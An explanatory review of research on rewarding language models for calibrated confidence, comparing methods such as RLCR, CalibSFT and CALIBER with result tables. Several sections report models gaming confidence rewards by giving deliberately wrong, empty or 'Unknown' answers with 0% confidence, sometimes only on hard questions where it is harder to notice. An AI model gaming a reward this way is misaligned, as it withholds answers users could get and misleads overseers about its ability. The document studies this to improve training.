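Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in it.

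The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present. The last row is calculated from RLCR's accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
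| Always 62.1% confidence | 62.1% | 0 | 0.235 | 0.50 |

RLCR cut the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but giving the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would have cut it to about 0.235. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing overconfidence, and only about 0.025 came from telling right answers from wrong ones. That smaller gain is still real, since the trained model used the whole range of confidence and was right more often when its confidence was higher.

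On six other datasets, the RLCR model had an average ECE of 0.21, against 0.46 for correctness-only training, and an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.50. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated on one of them, CommonsenseQA, because it gave 85 to 100% confidence on every dataset and happened to get about 90% of the answers right on that one.

Researchers disagree about whether RLCR makes answers worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, after RLCR and 40.0% after correctness-only training. Across all five of the paper's mathematics tests, the average was 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with correctness-only training. A later study of the same model, by Wang and colleagues, found slightly higher accuracy with RLCR, so any loss of accuracy is probably small on average.

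Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect some conflict between rewarding correctness and rewarding calibration. Even an overconfident model's most confident responses are more likely to be right than its other responses, so if training lowers average confidence by making confident responses rarer, it also makes right answers rarer. They therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence that follows. This also removes the direct incentive for hacking, because the reward for attaching low confidence to a wrong answer no longer reinforces the answer itself.

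### Have models really learned to answer wrongly?

Language models trained on confidence rewards have gamed them, although some of the demonstrations made this easy. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed an unsure model to answer −1, which was never right, with 0% confidence.

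When the reward combined correctness with log loss, the model learned to answer −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was 0%, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00. On the same task, RLCR produced real predictions, with 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, where the prompt did not offer the −1 option, the log-loss version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of reward hacking.

Training on the Brier score alone failed on HotpotQA too. The starting model had 63% accuracy, but it soon gave only empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Accuracy and ECE both fell to zero, so ranking these models by calibration error would have put this one first.

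Tan and colleagues found hacking under milder conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with various rewards and measured accuracy by question difficulty. The HotpotQA questions below also had some paragraphs missing. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
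| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 42.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier term eliminated about 16% of the model's correct answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on the hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because the model is more likely to have less than a 50% chance of answering correctly when a question is hard. Such selective hacking is harder to notice than a total collapse, and Tan and colleagues warn that a developer might miss it if overall accuracy rose during training.

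The incentive doesn't always have this effect. On BigMath, doubling the Brier term changed almost nothing, even on hard questions that the model usually got wrong. On DeepMath, the same reward eliminated nearly all correct answers, including those to easy questions. Tan and colleagues don't establish why the two results differed.

Some of the hacked responses were "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That isn't dishonest, and a user might prefer it to a bad guess. But on DeepMath, a model trained only for correctness got more than a third of the problems right at every difficulty level, so the hacked model was giving up on many problems it could have learned to solve.

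A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. A hybrid of the Brier score and log loss passed Tan and colleagues' test, but training with it gave only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when the reward was for correctness only. The theorem shows which behavior has the highest expected reward, but training may not produce that behavior.

All these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Damani and colleagues suspect that hacking depends on model size as well as on the data, so larger models may behave differently.

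### Why can a proper reward leave resolution low?

Damani and colleagues also tried a version of Brier-only training that couldn't change the answers. They took the model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, meaning the confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant confidence would have achieved, even though the reward was strictly proper and the model didn't hack it. The researchers suspect that the earlier training had left too little variety in the model's responses.

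Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied this lack of variety by sampling ten responses per question from three models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had much the same high confidence as right ones.

They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC didn't rise, and the model kept using only a few confidence values for each question. It could reduce ECE by replacing a frequently used value with one closer to its average accuracy, without using any information about individual answers. After training, its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

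The cause lies in how the model learns. Suppose it can state several confidence values, and π_i is the probability that it states value i. Let u_i be the expected reward for that value and J the average expected reward over all the values. The training signal for value i is then

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

A confidence value that the model rarely states gets a weak training signal, even if its expected reward is high. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 98% of responses and 30% confidence in the other 2%. The expected Brier reward is −0.63 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%, so 30% is better. But the signal favoring 30% is its frequency times its margin over the average reward, 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, the signal would be about 13 times as strong.

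The model may not even sample the better confidence value, 30%. Wang and colleagues used eight responses per question at each training step. If each response had a 2% chance of giving 30%, about 85% of these groups would not include it, so there would be nothing to compare the 95% with.

RLCR's test results were better than the flat training curve suggests. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, it raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. C3RL, another method that trains correctness and confidence together, failed more clearly. It lowered ECE on the same benchmarks from 0.34 to 0.28, but AUROC also fell, from 0.72 to 0.68.

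### Teaching a wider range of confidence first

Wang and colleagues propose a fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15. The targets average 0.30, so they are calibrated for the question as a whole, but they also teach the model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

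The model got many questions right every time or wrong every time, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. To keep the model from learning only those extremes, the researchers chose equal numbers of responses for each target value. They trained it to state the target confidence on every response, but to copy the reasoning only from correct ones.

| Training | Math: accuracy | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | General: accuracy | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
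|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The combination had the best ECE and AUROC of the four. CalibSFT also improved both measures for the other four reinforcement-learning methods the researchers tried, though for C3RL the AUROC gain on the general benchmarks was less than 0.01.

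CalibSFT on its own also improved calibration while worsening discrimination. On the general benchmarks, which were unlike its training data, it cut ECE almost in half, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

### How the training algorithm can distort a proper reward

Most of these studies used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to the same question and favors those whose rewards are above the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can favor overconfidence.

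Suppose a model forecasts an event with a true probability of 80%, and a group contains one forecast of 80% and one of 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast gets a Brier reward 0.03 higher than the 80% forecast. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast's reward is 0.17 lower. On average, the honest 80% forecast gets a reward 0.01 higher.

After the division, the better forecast in each pair gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap was. The 90% forecast gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in the other 20%, for an average of +0.6. Training therefore favors the exaggerated forecast, even though the reward is strictly proper.

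In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) measured the effect on synthetic data. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.239 and an AUROC of 0.750. Removing the division by the group's standard deviation lowered ECE to 0.002 and raised AUROC to 0.823, while accuracy stayed at 75.1%. Two other common algorithms performed about as well as this modified GRPO.

Damani and colleagues left out the division, as did Tan and colleagues. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also leaves it out and warns that the division can cause extreme changes in confidence. Ma and colleagues reported that RLCR pushed confidence toward extreme values. Their description of GRPO includes the division, so the algorithm may be part of the cause.

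### What should the confidence be trained to match?

A model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning or after it has answered. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are different forecasts and need different targets. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves that kind of question, so its confidence should match its success rate over several attempts. Afterward, it can also judge the answer it gave, so its confidence should match whether that answer is right.

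The model was trained to give both forecasts, with a squared-error reward for each and a separate reward for correctness to prevent reward hacking. On a set of math problems, the 7-billion-parameter version had an ECE 52.5% lower than that of the best method that asked for confidence only once. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best.

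The training target for confidence affects resolution. If the target is the success rate on the question, every answer to that question should get the same confidence. Ma and colleagues compared a model trained on success rates alone with one trained on a mixture of success rates and individual results. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained on the mixture had an AUROC of 0.951 and an ECE of 0.130, compared with 0.836 and 0.433 for the model trained on success rates alone.

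Ma and colleagues base their reward on the absolute difference between confidence and target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gets a question right 30% of the time, and the target gives equal weight to that success rate and the individual result. The target is again 0.65 for a right answer and 0.15 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, a confidence of 0.30 minimizes the expected squared error, but 0.15, the more common target, minimizes the expected absolute error. Even so, their method had a slightly lower average ECE than RLCR, at 0.128 against 0.139, so an improper reward doesn't always visibly harm calibration.

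### How much of the gain is just the base rate?

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At every step, the agent stated its confidence that it would eventually complete the task. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts.

Four versions of the calibration reward cut ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. An agent that always stated the base rate of 5.7% would also have had a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the change came from the agent learning the base rate.

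The agent also got better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Training raised its AUROC over the first three steps of each attempt from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for an agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format. Most of this gain came from recognizing which tasks were difficult. When the agent succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others, training didn't detectably improve its ability to tell those attempts apart. In a second simulated environment, training did improve this ability, but only in the early steps.

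Hathidara also added a small bonus for moderate confidence, to keep the agent from always saying 0% or 100%. The bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50%. With the Brier reward, the best confidence for a step with a chance p of success is then

$$c=\frac{p+0.2}{1.4}.$$

An agent with no chance of success should therefore report 14% confidence. Averaged over all steps, this formula makes confidence about 13 percentage points too high, close to the ECE of 0.115 that Hathidara measured for this reward. The bonus may prevent one kind of collapse, but it makes the reward improper.

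In a separate test on recorded attempts at online shopping, training with rewards based on the Brier score and on absolute error gave similar AUROCs, 0.864 and 0.839, compared with 0.559 without any confidence reward. The similar scores don't show that absolute error is safe, because pushing every forecast further from 50% can leave AUROC unchanged.

### What if calibration error is the training objective?

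RLCR and the methods that followed it score each response separately. ECE can't do this because it compares averages over groups of responses. It is also hard to use in ordinary neural-network training, which relies on small adjustments, because binning makes its value jump suddenly.

*Meta-Calibration* (2021) deals with this by replacing the bins and the right-or-wrong labels with smooth approximations. *ESD* (2023) adds another trainable calibration measure to log loss, because a classifier can be calibrated without being accurate. Log loss also penalizes a classifier that gives every input the same confidence, so this training doesn't show what would happen with calibration error alone. The collapse to constant confidence under a pure ECE objective is therefore predicted from the mathematics, whereas Damani and Tan and their colleagues observed the deliberate errors.

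Rewarding low ECE would strongly push a model toward giving every answer the same confidence. Suppose ECE is computed on batches of 128 answers with ten bins, and the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. Chance alone gives it an average ECE of about 0.088 per batch. If it said 50% every time, its average ECE would be about 0.035, so training would push even this model to stop distinguishing answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

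Adding log loss helps, but how much depends on the weights. The ideal model's log loss is 0.50 and the constant's is 0.69, so the constant scores better overall only if ECE has more than about 3.7 times the weight of log loss. But giving ECE only about 0.2 times the weight of log loss already rewards the model for replacing every confidence between 40% and 60% with 50%.
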